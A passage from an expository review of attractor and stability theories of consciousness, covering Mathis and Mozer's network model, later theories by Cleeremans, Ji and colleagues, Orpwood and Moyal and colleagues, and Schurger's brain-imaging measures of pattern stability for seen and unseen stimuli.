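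The new result also removes some of the original motivation for the model. Marcel's contrast suggested that becoming conscious of a word goes with selecting a single meaning for it. If context also narrows the meaning of unseen words, selection can happen without awareness. Selection could still be necessary for awareness, but the link between them is less striking.

Another finding is harder to explain with the model. Context-dependent priming by masked words appeared only when subjects, all right-handed, used the right hand to respond to real words. In the model, priming occurs inside the module for word meaning, so the hand should make no difference. The effect of hand needs confirmation, because Rohaut and colleagues had not expected it and had adjusted the masking until they found evidence that subjects processed the masked words' meaning. Their third experiment tested the effect more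 directly, though, by having each subject use both response arrangements.

*Specifying attentional top-down influences on subsequent unconscious semantic processing* describes priming by the meaning of masked words as reliable but dependent on available attention and on the task a person has prepared for. The 1996 model includes neither attention nor task preparation. Its published rule for widening attractors also has no decay, although masked priming fades quickly. Rohaut and colleagues therefore presented the target only 116 milliseconds after the onset of a masked prime. Methods for studying unconscious processing are still under discussion, and Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), who hold a range of theoretical views, present ten recommendations for designing, analysing and reporting such studies.

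### Responding to an unseen square

The second simulation concerns metacontrast masking, in which a later shape hides an earlier one beside it. Alpern described the effect in 1953. A square of light flashes for 50 milliseconds, and two flanking squares flash after it, one on each side. If the onsets are about 10 milliseconds apart, people see a solid bar. At about 120 milliseconds they see the centre square followed by the flankers. At about 75 milliseconds they see only the flankers.

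In 1962 Fehrer and Raab asked people to respond as soon as they detected anything. Responses took about 160 milliseconds at every delay. If people had waited until they were aware of something, they should have been much slower at the middle delay, because the flankers were the first thing they saw at that delay.

Mathis and Mozer's simulation has two modules. The perceptual module has three possible interpretations (centre square, flankers or solid bar). Its output feeds a response module, which sums the activity and detects only whether something is present.

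| Delay in the model | Stable percept | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cycles | Bar | 54 cycles |
| 35 cycles | Flankers only | 51 cycles |
| 60 cycles | Centre square, then flankers | 51 cycles |

At the middle delay, activity from the centre square reaches the response module and starts the response, which is enough for detection. But the activity disappears before the perceptual module can stabilise on the square, as awareness requires.

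The simulation does not explain why the flankers hide the square, because Mathis and Mozer assumed that a mechanism in the mapping network suppresses activity from the centre square. They noted that researchers had not agreed on an adequate model of this kind of masking. The constant response times follow from letting early activity drive a simple response. A model in which awareness required something other than stability could produce them in the same way, as long as the response didn't have to wait for awareness.

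The delays also suggest a time scale of roughly 2 milliseconds per cycle, since 5, 35 and 60 cycles stand for about 10, 75 and 120 milliseconds. The priming simulation uses the same ratio for its masked prime, which lasts 5 cycles for 10 milliseconds. At this rate, the 3.4 cycles that a seen congruent prime saved in the model would be about 7 milliseconds, whereas people saved 42. This indicates that the model is far from predicting actual durations, though Mathis and Mozer did not propose this conversion and said they wanted to account qualitatively for a broad variety of data.

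Mathis and Mozer predicted that the separation between awareness and response would weaken or disappear in harder tasks. Telling a centre square from a centre circle requires more detailed information, and the flankers may arrive before enough of it has accumulated. In later simulations by Mozer and colleagues, stability mattered for fine discriminations but hardly for simple choices. This supports the prediction for the model, but only an experiment can show whether people behave this way.

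Related experiments show that unseen stimuli can affect at least some discriminations. *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* describes tasks in which people press one key for the digit 1 and another for 2. A masked digit shown just before the target commonly speeds the response if it calls for the same key, so some information about the masked digit's identity must have reached the response system. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because people are responding to a visible target and choosing between two familiar digits, which requires little stability in the model. A better test would compare detecting the masked square with identifying a masked shape from a large set, using unpractised responses.

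### Early guesses

The third simulation tests whether settling into a state affects what happens next. Levy and Pashler (1996) showed people degraded words that were hard to read. In one condition, the subjects identified the word in their own time. In the other, they first had to answer within a window of 600 to 900 milliseconds, and then gave an unhurried answer.

To model the quick answer, Mathis and Mozer forced the network into the nearest attractor after 20 cycles. They chose 20 cycles so that the network's quick answers would be right as often as people's, 61 per cent of the time. The network then continued from that attractor until it settled again.

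| Probability of a correct unhurried answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No quick answer first | .970 | .965 |
| Quick answer first, all trials | .967 | .962 |
| After a correct quick answer | .992 | 1.000 |
| After an incorrect quick answer | .925 | .901 |

An early choice can keep the network in the correct attractor when noisy input might otherwise have carried it on to a wrong one, but it can also keep the network in a wrong attractor that it would otherwise have only passed through. These effects balance in this experiment, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Mathis and Mozer noted that the effects might not balance for other measures, such as reaction time.

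They admitted that other models could explain these data too. A third factor might affect both answers without the first influencing the second. For instance, suppose that 80 per cent of the words are easy, and that people get them right 73 per cent of the time when hurried and always when unhurried. The other 20 per cent are hard, and people get them right 14 per cent of the time when hurried and 83 per cent when unhurried. A wrong hurried answer then makes it more likely that the word was hard. The probability of a correct unhurried answer is .992 after a correct hurried answer and .925 after an incorrect one, exactly as in the human data. These rates are invented to fit, so they are no evidence that the words differed in this way, but they show that a causal effect is not needed to explain the data.

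Even if the first answer affected the second, that would not show that a conscious state was the cause. The experiment compared correct guesses with incorrect ones and did not vary whether people were aware of what they guessed.

### The 2004 version

With Jennifer Finger and Michael Colagrosso, Mozer and Mathis developed the model into an account of access consciousness. It keeps the stability condition but replaces the score with a running average of the speed:

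d̄(t) = 0.9 d̄(t−1) + 0.1 ‖s(t) − s(t−1)‖.

The state counts as stable once this average falls below 0.25. If the state has been moving at a steady speed of 1 and suddenly stops, the average shrinks by a tenth at each step and drops below 0.25 after 14 steps.

The model simulates a 1994 experiment by Debner and Jacoby in which people saw a masked word, such as "table", and then had to add two letters to complete the stem "tab". In some trials they had to use the masked word if they could, and in others they had to use any other word. In the model, the word enters working memory only if the perceptual pathway (the equivalent of a module) stabilises on it. It can then guide the completion according to the instructions. A shorter exposure still primes the word within the pathway but puts no copy in working memory. Stability therefore controls which information a person can use flexibly, but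 it does so because Mozer and colleagues built that rule into the model.

They also made a new prediction for experiments in which people have to respond at a set moment. Priming should change accuracy most if that moment falls near the middle of the period in which accuracy climbs from chance to nearly perfect. This is reasonable but not very distinctive, because any model in which a prime gives processing a head start would produce the largest difference where accuracy is rising fastest.

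In the 1996 theory, a stable output of any module enters consciousness. Mozer later added that access requires a working connection between the perceptual pathway and a pathway that produces responses, and suggested that frontal areas of the brain might provide this connection. A stable state that could not influence a response would therefore not be access-conscious. He also proposed that attention, though not essential, amplifies some representations and so makes the network more likely to settle on them.

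Mozer and colleagues obtained similar results from a second version built as a belief network, which calculates the probability of each interpretation. In both versions, the second pathway was more likely to respond correctly when the first pathway's output was familiar and lasted longer. The belief network's graphs plot the time each pathway took to reach a criterion, while the attractor network's graphs plot the time to stability. A lasting, familiar output therefore seems to matter more for access than the way a network settles.

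## Later theories that use stability or attractors

For Mathis and Mozer, stability determines whether a module's output becomes conscious. Later theorists kept the idea that networks settle, but some made stability one requirement among several, others treated it as a by-product of competition across the whole brain, and some used it to explain what people fail to put into words.

### Stability as a matter of degree

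Cleeremans describes three properties that make up the quality of a representation. Stability in time is how long the representation can stay active. Strength is how many units take part and how active they are. Distinctiveness is how little its pattern overlaps with those for similar things. In an attractor network, a distinctive representation has a narrow basin, so only a few inputs lead to it. All three properties come in degrees, as does a content's availability to consciousness.

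On this view, high quality is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Cleeremans points to the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. He takes this and similar cases to suggest that even a strong pattern can stay unconscious if the person doesn't attend to it. He also considers an artificial network that has learned to detect faces. It may hold a stable pattern whenever a face is present, but it has no knowledge that it does. He therefore adds a second condition, meta-representation, in which a further system represents the first representation. Without a condition like this, he argues, a stability theory would count many physical systems as slightly conscious and leave unclear how stability produces any aspect of consciousness.

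Mozer and colleagues suggested that practising a skill makes its intermediate states too brief to be conscious. Cleeremans suggests instead that practice can make a representation so strong that it drives behaviour without intention or monitoring, although the person can still become conscious of it by attending to it. Recordings from people learning a skill could help to distinguish these accounts, because the relevant patterns should become briefer on the first and stronger on the second.

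Cleeremans's theory requires activation patterns to be stable in the sense that they persist. Clear awareness of a content whose pattern was fleeting, weak and indistinct would be evidence against the theory. If the pattern were fleeting but strong, the result would be harder to interpret, because Cleeremans does not specify how far one property can make up for another. His claim about stability is therefore difficult to test separately from his claims about strength and distinctiveness.

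### Settling across the whole brain

Maia and Cleeremans (2005), in *Consciousness*, propose that conscious experience reflects stable states that the brain reaches by constraint satisfaction on a nearly global scale. The connection weights are the constraints, as in the Necker-cube network, which satisfied them by settling on one reading of the drawing. In their account, coalitions of neurons compete to provide the interpretation, and the winning coalition determines what the person experiences and can report. The prefrontal cortex influences the competition by keeping goals and recent information active.

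Mathis and Mozer assumed that settling happens inside each module. Maia and Cleeremans think the cortex has too many two-way connections for its modules to be so self-contained. They also cite the McGurk effect, in which the sight of a speaker's lips changes the speech sound that a listener hears, though two modules that settled separately and exchanged outputs might also produce this effect. One clear advantage of a global account is that it can exclude the circuit that keeps the body upright, because that circuit's lasting pattern is not part of the winning coalition.

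In this theory, stability is both a cause and an effect of joining the winning coalition. Sustained firing makes a representation more likely to join, and the coalition's other members then help sustain its firing. Maia and Cleeremans cite experiments from 1964 in which electrical stimulation of the sensory cortex produced a sensation only if it was strong enough and lasted long enough. Persistence itself may have produced the sensation, or the activity may have needed that time to win the competition. The same uncertainty applies to any finding that conscious contents have stable patterns.

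A stable activation pattern for one stimulus can also keep another stimulus out of awareness. In Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues' simulation of the attentional blink, the first target creates a state that recurrent connections sustain for a short time. This state competes with any second target that arrives during that time, so the network cannot process the second target effectively.

Block has suggested that losing coalitions might also contribute to experience, even though people cannot report them. Maia and Cleeremans reply that people see one version of the Necker cube or the other, not a mixture. They acknowledge that this is not decisive, because an unreportable mixture would not show up in what people say. They also acknowledge that they are relying partly on their own experience.

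In Maia and Cleeremans's theory, consciousness requires the brain to settle into a persistent, widespread state. The theory would be hard to defend if people clearly perceived something while the brain-wide competition was still undecided, or if a widespread stable state represented something they were unaware of. Maia and Cleeremans also leave open why experience seems continuous if consciousness is a sequence of stable "snapshots".

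### How attractors lose information

In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (2023), Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues use attractors to explain why phenomenal experience seems full of detail yet hard to describe. They define the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability as the amount of that information lost in later processing.

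The explanation starts from the way attractors divide a continuous space of possible activity patterns into separate regions, called basins. Without noise or new input, every state in a basin leads to the same attractor. Specifying an attractor's exact location in the space requires the activity of every neuron, but a simple label, such as a word, can distinguish it from the other attractors without describing the pattern.

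Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a recurrent network that David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. The trained network had a point attractor for each of the eight possible combinations, and it stayed at one until a new pulse pushed it into another's basin. Ji and colleagues also describe recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, where local groups of neurons had one to three distinct response modes and jumped between them. A classifier identified sounds with 86.2 per cent accuracy from the modes alone and 87.3 per cent from the full activity. Reducing the activity to modes therefore lost very little information about which sound the mouse had heard, though it may have lost other detail.

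In the model, an input starts a trajectory X in working memory, the trajectory ends near an attractor A, and the attractor produces a verbal report M. Ji and colleagues base the last step on global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious by entering a shared system that makes it available across the brain. In that theory, other processes can use a content only if the brain amplifies and maintains it for roughly 100 milliseconds. Ji and colleagues infer that speech and long-term memory receive the attractor but not the trajectory that led to it.

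They measure richness by entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of trajectory x. Entropy is the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to specify which trajectory occurred. The conditional entropy H(X|A) is the number of bits still missing once the attractor is known, and it measures what the attractor has lost.

Suppose there are sixteen equally likely trajectories, and four end in each of four attractors, which stand for scarlet, crimson, navy and turquoise. The person says "red" for the first two and "blue" for the others. Identifying the trajectory takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the attractor 2 bits and the report 1 bit. Knowing only the attractor leaves four possible trajectories, so 2 of the 4 bits are missing. Knowing only the report leaves eight, so 3 are missing.

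The general result follows from

H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A).

This holds because a complete trajectory determines its attractor. If several trajectories lead to the same attractor, the last term is positive, so the attractor is less rich than the trajectory. The difference cannot be recovered from the report, because the report depends on the trajectory only through the attractor.

Attractors also reduce the variety of states that a network passes through. If a network spends equal time in each of sixteen states, the entropy of its momentary state is 4 bits. If four of those states are attractors, and the network spends 90 per cent of its time evenly among them and the rest evenly among the other twelve, the entropy falls to about 2.6 bits. Ji and colleagues conclude that settling into attractors faster and staying in them longer lowers the limit on how rich experience can be. O'Brien and Opie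 had identified experience with stable activity, but on this account greater stability limits how detailed experience can be.

For communication between people, Ji and colleagues prefer Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given state. In their example, Bob almost always thinks of Beethoven when Alice thinks of tennis. Bob's thought is a good statistical clue to Alice's, so the conditional entropy is low, but it would be little help in reconstructing her experience. Ji and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity to derive an upper limit on how much of Alice's experience her words fail to convey to Bob, and this limit rises with the difference between their brains.

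### Whether experience belongs to the trajectory or the attractor

Ji and colleagues say that their model is neutral on this question. It requires only that the trajectory, together with the brain's connections, fully determine the experience S. In the example with sixteen trajectories, this permits at least three possibilities:

| Bits | S is the trajectory | S is the attractor | S is the route within the basin |
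|---|---|---|---|
| Richness of the experience | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Missing from the attractor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Missing from the report | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the last column, the experience depends only on which of the four routes the activity took to its attractor, regardless of which attractor it reached. The person would then be unable to report anything about the experience, which is odd, but the model does not exclude it.

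The argument has a gap, as the table shows. Ji and colleagues say that experiences are richer in the moment than in later recollection, and they support this with the richness of the trajectory. But their proof shows only that an experience cannot be richer than the trajectory, so it could still be less rich. If the experience is the attractor, it loses nothing until the person puts it into words. Their argument therefore needs the further assumption that something about the trajectory is also conscious. The claim that richness is lost in the report is better supported, because words are usually coarser than attractors. Ji and colleagues point out that this loss occurs even if the experience is the attractor.

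They expect a large loss of information before the report, because a trajectory involves billions of neurons and working memory holds only a few items. This comparison may exaggerate the loss, because entropy counts every difference between trajectories, including random variation in firing that may not affect experience.

Ji and colleagues give two reasons for including the path. The first is that transient and attractor states in working memory may occur in the same circuits and differ only in how long attention amplifies them, so if the attractor states are conscious, it is reasonable to think the transient ones are too. This argument assumes that duration makes no difference to consciousness, which Mathis and Mozer deny. The second reason is that people say they experience more than they can describe.

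Ji and colleagues also explain such reports without requiring a conscious trajectory. An attractor might encode the size of its own basin, and therefore roughly how much detail has been lost. They apply this idea to George Sperling's 1960 experiments, in which participants briefly saw a grid of letters. Participants could name the roughly four letters in whichever row he asked for, but not those in the other rows afterward, although they said they had seen more. Ji and colleagues suggest that the attractor contained the requested row, a summary of the grid and an estimate of the missing information. Participants would then report a rich experience whether or not they had been conscious of the missing letters, so their reports can't show whether they had been.

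The model requires attractors in the strict sense for the contents that people report, and these attractors must last long enough for other processes to use them. If the experience itself belongs to the trajectory, it need not be stable in any sense. The model would be wrong if reports contained information about the trajectory that the attractor lacked. For instance, people might reliably say whether a percept had formed directly or after wavering, even though the activity ended in the same attractor each time. Ji and colleagues could reply that there were two attractors, one for each history. To rule this out, experimenters would have to identify the attractors from brain activity before looking at the reports.

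### Orpwood's repeating networks

Orpwood (2013), in *Qualia Could Arise from Information Processing in Local Cortical Networks*, gives the attractor a more direct role, as the source of qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the blueness of blue. He thinks a small local network can produce qualia, although feedback from other areas must first help it settle.

Orpwood bases his argument on networks whose output returns as their input. Suppose a network in V4, a visual area involved in colour, has learned to recognise the firing pattern that blue light produces. It responds with its own pattern, which represents the identity of the input, and this pattern then returns to the network. In an attractor state, the output is the same as the input, so Orpwood reasons that the network is now recognising its own representation. In his account, the network first recognises what the input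 is, then on later passes what it is like, how it appears, and finally how it seems. He identifies this last stage with a quale.

The weakness is that nothing in the network changes from one pass to the next. Orpwood says that both the firing pattern and the message assigned to it stay the same, so the progression from "is" to "seems" occurs only in the description of the activity. The four-unit network also reproduces its stored pattern at every update once it has settled, and it is hard to see why the same reasoning wouldn't imply that it has qualia. Cleeremans would require a second system to represent the first, whereas Orpwood expects a single network to do both jobs by repetition.

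Researchers can test his predictions without accepting this argument. When a person attends to a stimulus, the firing pattern in the relevant local network should repeat over several cycles, and stop if something distracts the person. The repetition should be most likely in cortical layers 2/3 and the upper part of layer 5, where neurons have dense local connections and also reach the top layer, which receives feedback from other areas. Orpwood hopes researchers can find a signature of the repetition in recordings from outside the skull, perhaps in rhythms at around 40 cycles a second. The signature should be present during hallucinations and absent for masked stimuli. In binocular rivalry, it should follow only the image the person sees. If two brief stimuli come closer together until they seem to be one, their signatures should merge at the same point.

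Orpwood's theory thus requires an attractor that lasts at least a few cycles. A vivid perception of blue without any repeating pattern would count against it, as would a repeating pattern for an unseen stimulus. He acknowledges evidence that cortical networks often don't reach stable attractors and that the nearly stable states they pass through may carry the percept. If that is generally true, the output never quite matches the input, and the starting premise of his argument is false. Even a repeating pattern that accompanied every conscious percept would not show that repetition turns recognition into feeling, because it would also fit the theories of Mathis and Mozer and of O'Brien and Opie.

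### Stable boundaries around moving activity

*Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)* (Moyal, Fekete and Edelman, 2019) describes brain activity as itinerant, meaning that it wanders between coordinated patterns, and metastable, meaning that it stays near a pattern for a while before moving on, often abruptly. The theory does not require activity to come to rest. The contents of consciousness correspond to macrostates, which are groups of detailed activity patterns that play the same part in the system's overall behaviour. Experience is the trajectory through these macrostates. This suggests an answer to the question about snapshots, since a single macrostate is only part of the trajectory that makes up an experience.

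Moyal and colleagues require the grouping of detailed states into macrostates to preserve the boundaries between macrostates as the activity evolves. For example, a system might cycle through four detailed states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. If the macrostates are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, every state in the first leads to a state in the second and vice versa, so the boundary is preserved. If they are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, state 1 leads to a state in the same group but state 2 leads out of it, so the boundary is not preserved. The first grouping remains valid indefinitely, even though the system changes both its state and its macrostate at every step.

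Moyal and colleagues argue that macrostates must be discrete because people cannot distinguish arbitrarily small differences between sensations. This argument is not conclusive, because a person may be unable to tell shade 1 from shade 2, or shade 2 from shade 3, but still be able to tell 1 from 3. If shades that look the same had to share a macrostate, all three would share one, even though 1 and 3 look different. Moyal and colleagues could give each shade its own macrostate and say that people notice only larger differences. But then the limits of discrimination would no longer show where the boundaries between macrostates are, or that any exist.

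They propose to measure the amount of experience over a period by the topological complexity of the trajectory, which is roughly the features of the path's shape, such as loops, that survive stretching or bending. They note that more complex pictures often produce electrical brain activity with more independent dimensions. By this measure, activity that stopped changing would be a single point in state space and would presumably carry little or no experience. O'Brien and Opie's claim implies the opposite, because such a pattern would be as stable as possible.

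Moyal and colleagues require the set of boundaries between macrostates to be stable, which is not quite any of the four usual meanings of stability. Metastability adds some persistence, but only of macrostates, so the firing pattern can keep changing while a content lasts. Their view is therefore compatible with recordings of rapidly changing activity during perception. It would be harder to defend if people had clearly different experiences while their brains followed the same path through the same macrostates, or if someone had a rich experience while their brain activity barely changed. A fair test would require researchers to define the macrostates from the activity alone, because with enough freedom to redraw the boundaries afterward, they could make almost any recording match what people reported.

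## Schurger's measurements of seen and unseen stimuli

The theories described so far rest mainly on simulations and reinterpretations of older experiments. Aaron Schurger and his colleagues recorded brain activity to test whether it is more stable when people consciously see something. In 2010 they tested reproducibility by comparing the patterns that similar pictures evoke on different occasions. In 2015 they also tested persistence by following the pattern from moment to moment after a single stimulus.

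### Pictures that cancel out

Schurger, Pereira and colleagues (2010), in *Reproducibility Distinguishes Conscious from Nonconscious Neural Representations*, showed twelve people simple line drawings of faces and houses in two opposing colours of equal brightness. Prism lenses and a cardboard divider gave each eye its own image. If both eyes receive a red face on a green background, the person sees the face. If one eye instead receives a green face on a red background, the brain fuses the colours at every point into much the same yellow, and the face disappears.

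Dichoptic colour masking presents a complete picture to each eye in both the seen and unseen conditions. The hidden picture can reappear if the colours differ in brightness or the edges are too sharp, so the experimenters matched the brightness and slightly blurred the outlines. They also trained participants to keep their eyes still. Participants always saw a yellowish flickering square, but only sometimes saw an object in it.

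On each trial, people said whether the picture was a face or a house, guessing if necessary, and then bet a high or low amount of money on their answer. With visible pictures they were nearly always right and always bet high. With invisible ones they were right 54 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. They bet high on about a fifth of these trials, no more often after right answers than after wrong ones. If they had known what they were looking at, they should have bet high more often when they were right.

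In dichoptic masking, the two eyes' images agree in one condition and conflict in the other, so neurons that combine signals from both eyes receive different input. This difference could affect brain activity whether or not the person is aware of the picture. A faint stimulus that people see only some of the time avoids this problem.

### Comparing patterns by direction and length

Functional magnetic resonance imaging divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and estimates the activity in each. Schurger and colleagues first checked that the temporal lobes, which are important for recognising objects, held information about the pictures even when people couldn't see them. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort data into categories, to tell from the activity patterns whether a picture was a face or a house. It was right 63 per cent of the time for visible pictures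 and 58 per cent for invisible ones, where chance is 50. Both results were significantly better than chance, and they didn't differ significantly from each other.

A classifier trained on visible pictures did no better than chance on invisible ones, and vice versa. The most informative voxels for each kind of picture also formed separate clusters in the lower part of the right temporal lobe, on average across the twelve people, with the cluster for visible pictures further forward. Schurger and colleagues therefore used one set of voxels for each kind of picture and recorded the response to both kinds in both sets.

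They treated each response as a vector, an arrow from the origin of state space to the point that represents the activation pattern. The arrow's direction depends on how active the voxels are relative to one another, and its length depends on the overall strength of the activity. With two voxels, the arrows for the patterns (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, but the second is twice as long. The angle between the arrows from two trials with the same category of picture measures reproducibility, and a smaller angle means the pattern is more reproducible.

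In the voxels that best distinguished invisible pictures, the direction varied significantly less from trial to trial when the pictures were visible. The variability fell below its level at the picture's appearance for visible pictures and rose above it for invisible ones. In the voxels that best distinguished visible pictures, the researchers found no difference in variability between visible and invisible pictures.

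This location fits poorly with the claim that conscious contents have more reproducible patterns. If reproducibility made a content conscious, the difference should appear in the voxels that carry the most information about what people see. But in those voxels, the patterns for unseen pictures were just as reproducible as those for seen ones. The difference appeared in voxels where the brain seems to handle information about pictures people don't see. Schurger and colleagues concluded that the variability belongs mainly to these voxels, which fits their data but makes the result more a property of unconscious processing than of conscious content.

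### Weak signals and noisy directions

A weak response might produce the same result, because random activity would make up a larger share of each pattern and change its direction more. Schurger and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the lengths of the arrows. They found no difference between visible and invisible pictures in the average length or in how much the lengths varied, and concluded that a difference in signal-to-noise ratio was not enough to explain the effect.

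Their argument rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which the unseen picture evokes a weaker response and the noise stays the same, because the arrows would then be shorter. It doesn't rule out a weaker response combined with more noise. Suppose the response lies along one axis and the noise along another. If the response is 4 and the noise is +3 on one trial and −3 on the next, both arrows have length 5 and the angle between them is 74 degrees. If the response is 3 and the noise is ±4, the lengths are still 5, but the angle is 106 degrees.

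The lengths would match only if the extra noise happened, by coincidence, to make up for the weaker response. But the match need not be exact, because an experiment with twelve people could easily miss a small difference in length. The result therefore makes a difference in signal strength a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Schurger and colleagues suggested that conscious information might have a more discrete and therefore more stereotyped form, or that conscious patterns might be the settled states of recurrent networks. Schurger favoured the second idea in *Aaron Schurger on One Step Closer to Consciousness*, a short account for a general audience. He suspected that a pattern stabilises when it enters awareness by settling into a temporary agreement between connected processes, and said this needed further research.

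The 2010 experiment could not test that suspicion. It compared viewings that were tens of seconds apart, using only one reading from each. Because the blood responds slowly, that reading was taken four seconds after the picture appeared. Such readings can show whether two responses to houses were alike, but not whether either response held steady.

### Directional variance

In *Cortical activity is more stable when sensory stimuli are consciously perceived*, Schurger, Sarigiannidis and colleagues (2015) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which can follow a response from moment to moment. Sensors around the head detect the weak magnetic fields produced by electrical currents in large groups of neurons. They analysed signals from gradiometers, which measure how the field differs between nearby points, so they are less sensitive to distant interference. The researchers also recorded the electroencephalogram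 (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp.

As before, each pattern is an arrow in state space, but each axis now stands for a sensor instead of a voxel. To measure how much the direction varies, Schurger and colleagues scaled every arrow to a length of 1, averaged the scaled arrows and subtracted the length of the average from 1:

D = 1 − ‖(1/n) Σ v_i / ‖v_i‖‖,

where v_i is the i-th of n patterns and ‖v_i‖ is its length. This is the directional variance. It is 0 if all the arrows point the same way, and it can rise to 1 if they cancel out.

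If three patterns are drawn as arrows of length 1 with directions of 0, 10 and 20 degrees, their average points at 10 degrees. The middle arrow contributes 1 in that direction and each of the others contributes cos 10° = 0.985, so the average has a length of (1 + 0.985 + 0.985)/3 = 0.99. The directional variance is one minus this length, or about 0.01. With directions of 0, 90 and 180 degrees, the first and last arrows cancel, so the average has a length of 1/3 and the directional variance is about 0.67.

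Mathis and Mozer's stability score, by contrast, depends on the distance between successive states, so strength matters. If activity in two units grows from (1, 1) to (2, 2) to (3, 3), their score treats the network as moving quickly, while the directional variance is 0. If the activity flickers between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), their score treats it as almost perfectly stable, while the directional variance is 0.29. Directional variance therefore avoids one difficulty of the 1996 model, in which a resting network gets the highest possible stability score. In a recording, rest consists of weak, irregular activity, and its direction varies a great deal. (If every sensor read exactly zero, the pattern would have no direction and the measure would be undefined.)

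Directional variance also depends on the length of the recording. Suppose the direction turns steadily by 10 degrees from one reading to the next. The directional variance is 0.01 over three readings but 0.40 over nineteen, although the activity changes at the same rate. A claim that a pattern is stable by this measure therefore applies only to a particular stretch of time. The order of the readings does not affect the result, so the measure cannot distinguish a slow drift from rapid jitter over the same range of directions.

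### From one trial to the next, and from one moment to the next

The 2015 experiment used visual stimuli at the threshold of perception. *Robust, Transient Neural Dynamics during Conscious Perception* describes its method as dichoptic colour masking, the method used in 2010. Both descriptions can be true, because colours that don't quite cancel can leave a picture just visible enough for people to notice on some trials. Sorting trials by what people report reduces the problem of conflicting input to the eyes, provided that seen and unseen trials use the same images.

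One can calculate directional variance in two ways. To measure reproducibility, one takes the pattern at the same moment on many trials. To measure persistence, one takes the patterns at successive moments within one trial. The same directions can give opposite results:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Variance across trials | Variance within a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same changing sequence | 0°, 90°, 180° | 0°, 90°, 180° | 0°, 90°, 180° | 0 | 0.67 |
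| Different steady patterns | 0°, 0°, 0° | 90°, 90°, 90° | 180°, 180°, 180° | 0.67 | 0 |

Schurger and colleagues argued that lower variability across trials can matter for perception only if it is present on each single trial. This is persuasive up to a point, because a person sees a picture on one occasion and the brain has no set of recordings to average. They concluded that the pattern must be relatively stable within the trial. But in the first row of the table the pattern never stops changing, and a network that had learned the sequence 0°, 90°, 180° could still recognise it on a single occasion. Persistence within a trial therefore has to be measured separately from variability across trials.

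Schurger and colleagues found that variability across trials dropped sharply after the stimulus appeared, as it does in recordings from single neurons. This initial drop cannot distinguish seen from unseen stimuli, because the two kinds of trial diverged only afterwards. Once they diverged, the patterns varied less across seen trials than across unseen ones.

When Schurger and colleagues applied the measure across time within each trial, activity was also steadier on seen trials, and this difference coincided with the later difference across trials. The timing fits an attractor, because if activity on different trials enters the same attractor and stays there, the trials become more alike and each becomes steadier. But the two differences would also coincide if another process, such as a fall in background activity, reduced both kinds of variability.

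They could also use stability alone to classify individual trials as seen or unseen. This is more direct evidence than an average over many trials, because it links the stability of each response to what the person reported on that trial. Such a classifier can perform better than chance even if the two kinds of trial overlap heavily. Suppose directional variance averages 0.40 on seen trials and 0.45 on unseen ones, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A cutoff halfway between the averages would sort about 60 per cent of the trials correctly, but nearly a third of the seen trials would be less stable than the average unseen one.

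A theory that makes stability necessary for consciousness has to explain such exceptions. Its defenders could attribute them to the recording method, since sensors outside the head mix the relevant activity with other activity nearby. That is plausible, but if so, overlap between seen and unseen trials in scalp recordings would be only weak evidence against the theory, and only a clean separation would be strong evidence for it.

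### Signal strength in the 2015 experiment

Scaling every arrow to the same length removes differences in overall strength but not in the ratio of signal to noise. If the response to a stimulus is 1 along one axis and the noise is +1 or −1 along another, the directional variance is 0.29. Doubling the response while keeping the noise the same lowers the directional variance to 0.11, so a stronger response looks more stable. Schurger and colleagues reported that differences in signal strength could not account for their results, including those from the patients described below.

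Low stability can also make a response look weak. Researchers often average the electrical response over many trials, and many of the known differences between seen and unseen stimuli come from these averages. As *General Markers of Conscious Visual Perception and Their Timing* explains, activity that occurs at the same time on every trial survives averaging, while inconsistent activity cancels out. For example, three responses of strength 1 with directions of 0, 90 and 180 degrees have an average strength of only 0.33. Some of the weaker averages for unseen stimuli could therefore come from responses of normal strength that varied more from trial to trial.

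The same paper points out that if unseen trials are more variable, they affect when the difference between the two averages first becomes detectable. An experimenter might then misjudge when the neural correlate of seeing begins, even if the seen trials give a clear response. Variable timing could also explain part of the lower reproducibility. If the brain responds to unseen stimuli with the same steady pattern but starts sooner on some trials than on others, the patterns at any given moment will differ across trials. This would not explain why the pattern is also less steady within a trial.

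### Background rhythms

Brain rhythms are another possible explanation. A rhythm at 10 cycles a second reverses its contribution to the pattern every 50 milliseconds, so a strong rhythm makes the pattern's direction swing back and forth. If the steady part of a response is 1 along one axis and a rhythm alternates between +2 and −2 along another, the directional variance is 0.55. If the rhythm weakens to ±0.5, the variance falls to 0.11, although the steady part has not changed. The rhythm also adds to the variability across trials if the stimulus arrives at a different point in the cycle each time.

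*The Relationship between Trial-by-Trial Variability and Oscillations of Cortical Population Activity* (Daniel et al., 2019) found that, in MEG recordings, the drop in variability after a stimulus is closely associated with a drop in the power of alpha and beta rhythms (roughly 8 to 30 cycles a second). This bears most directly on the early drop in variability that Schurger and colleagues found before seen and unseen trials diverged. Testing whether rhythms also explain the later difference would require comparing seen and unseen trials in which the rhythms had equal power.

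If weaker rhythms do explain the result, the stability hypothesis could still be right. Daniel and colleagues suggest that suppressing these rhythms may allow sensory areas to produce more stable and reproducible representations of a stimulus. But the result would then be weaker evidence that the network settles into an attractor, because a network can suppress a background rhythm without doing so.

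### Patients with disorders of consciousness

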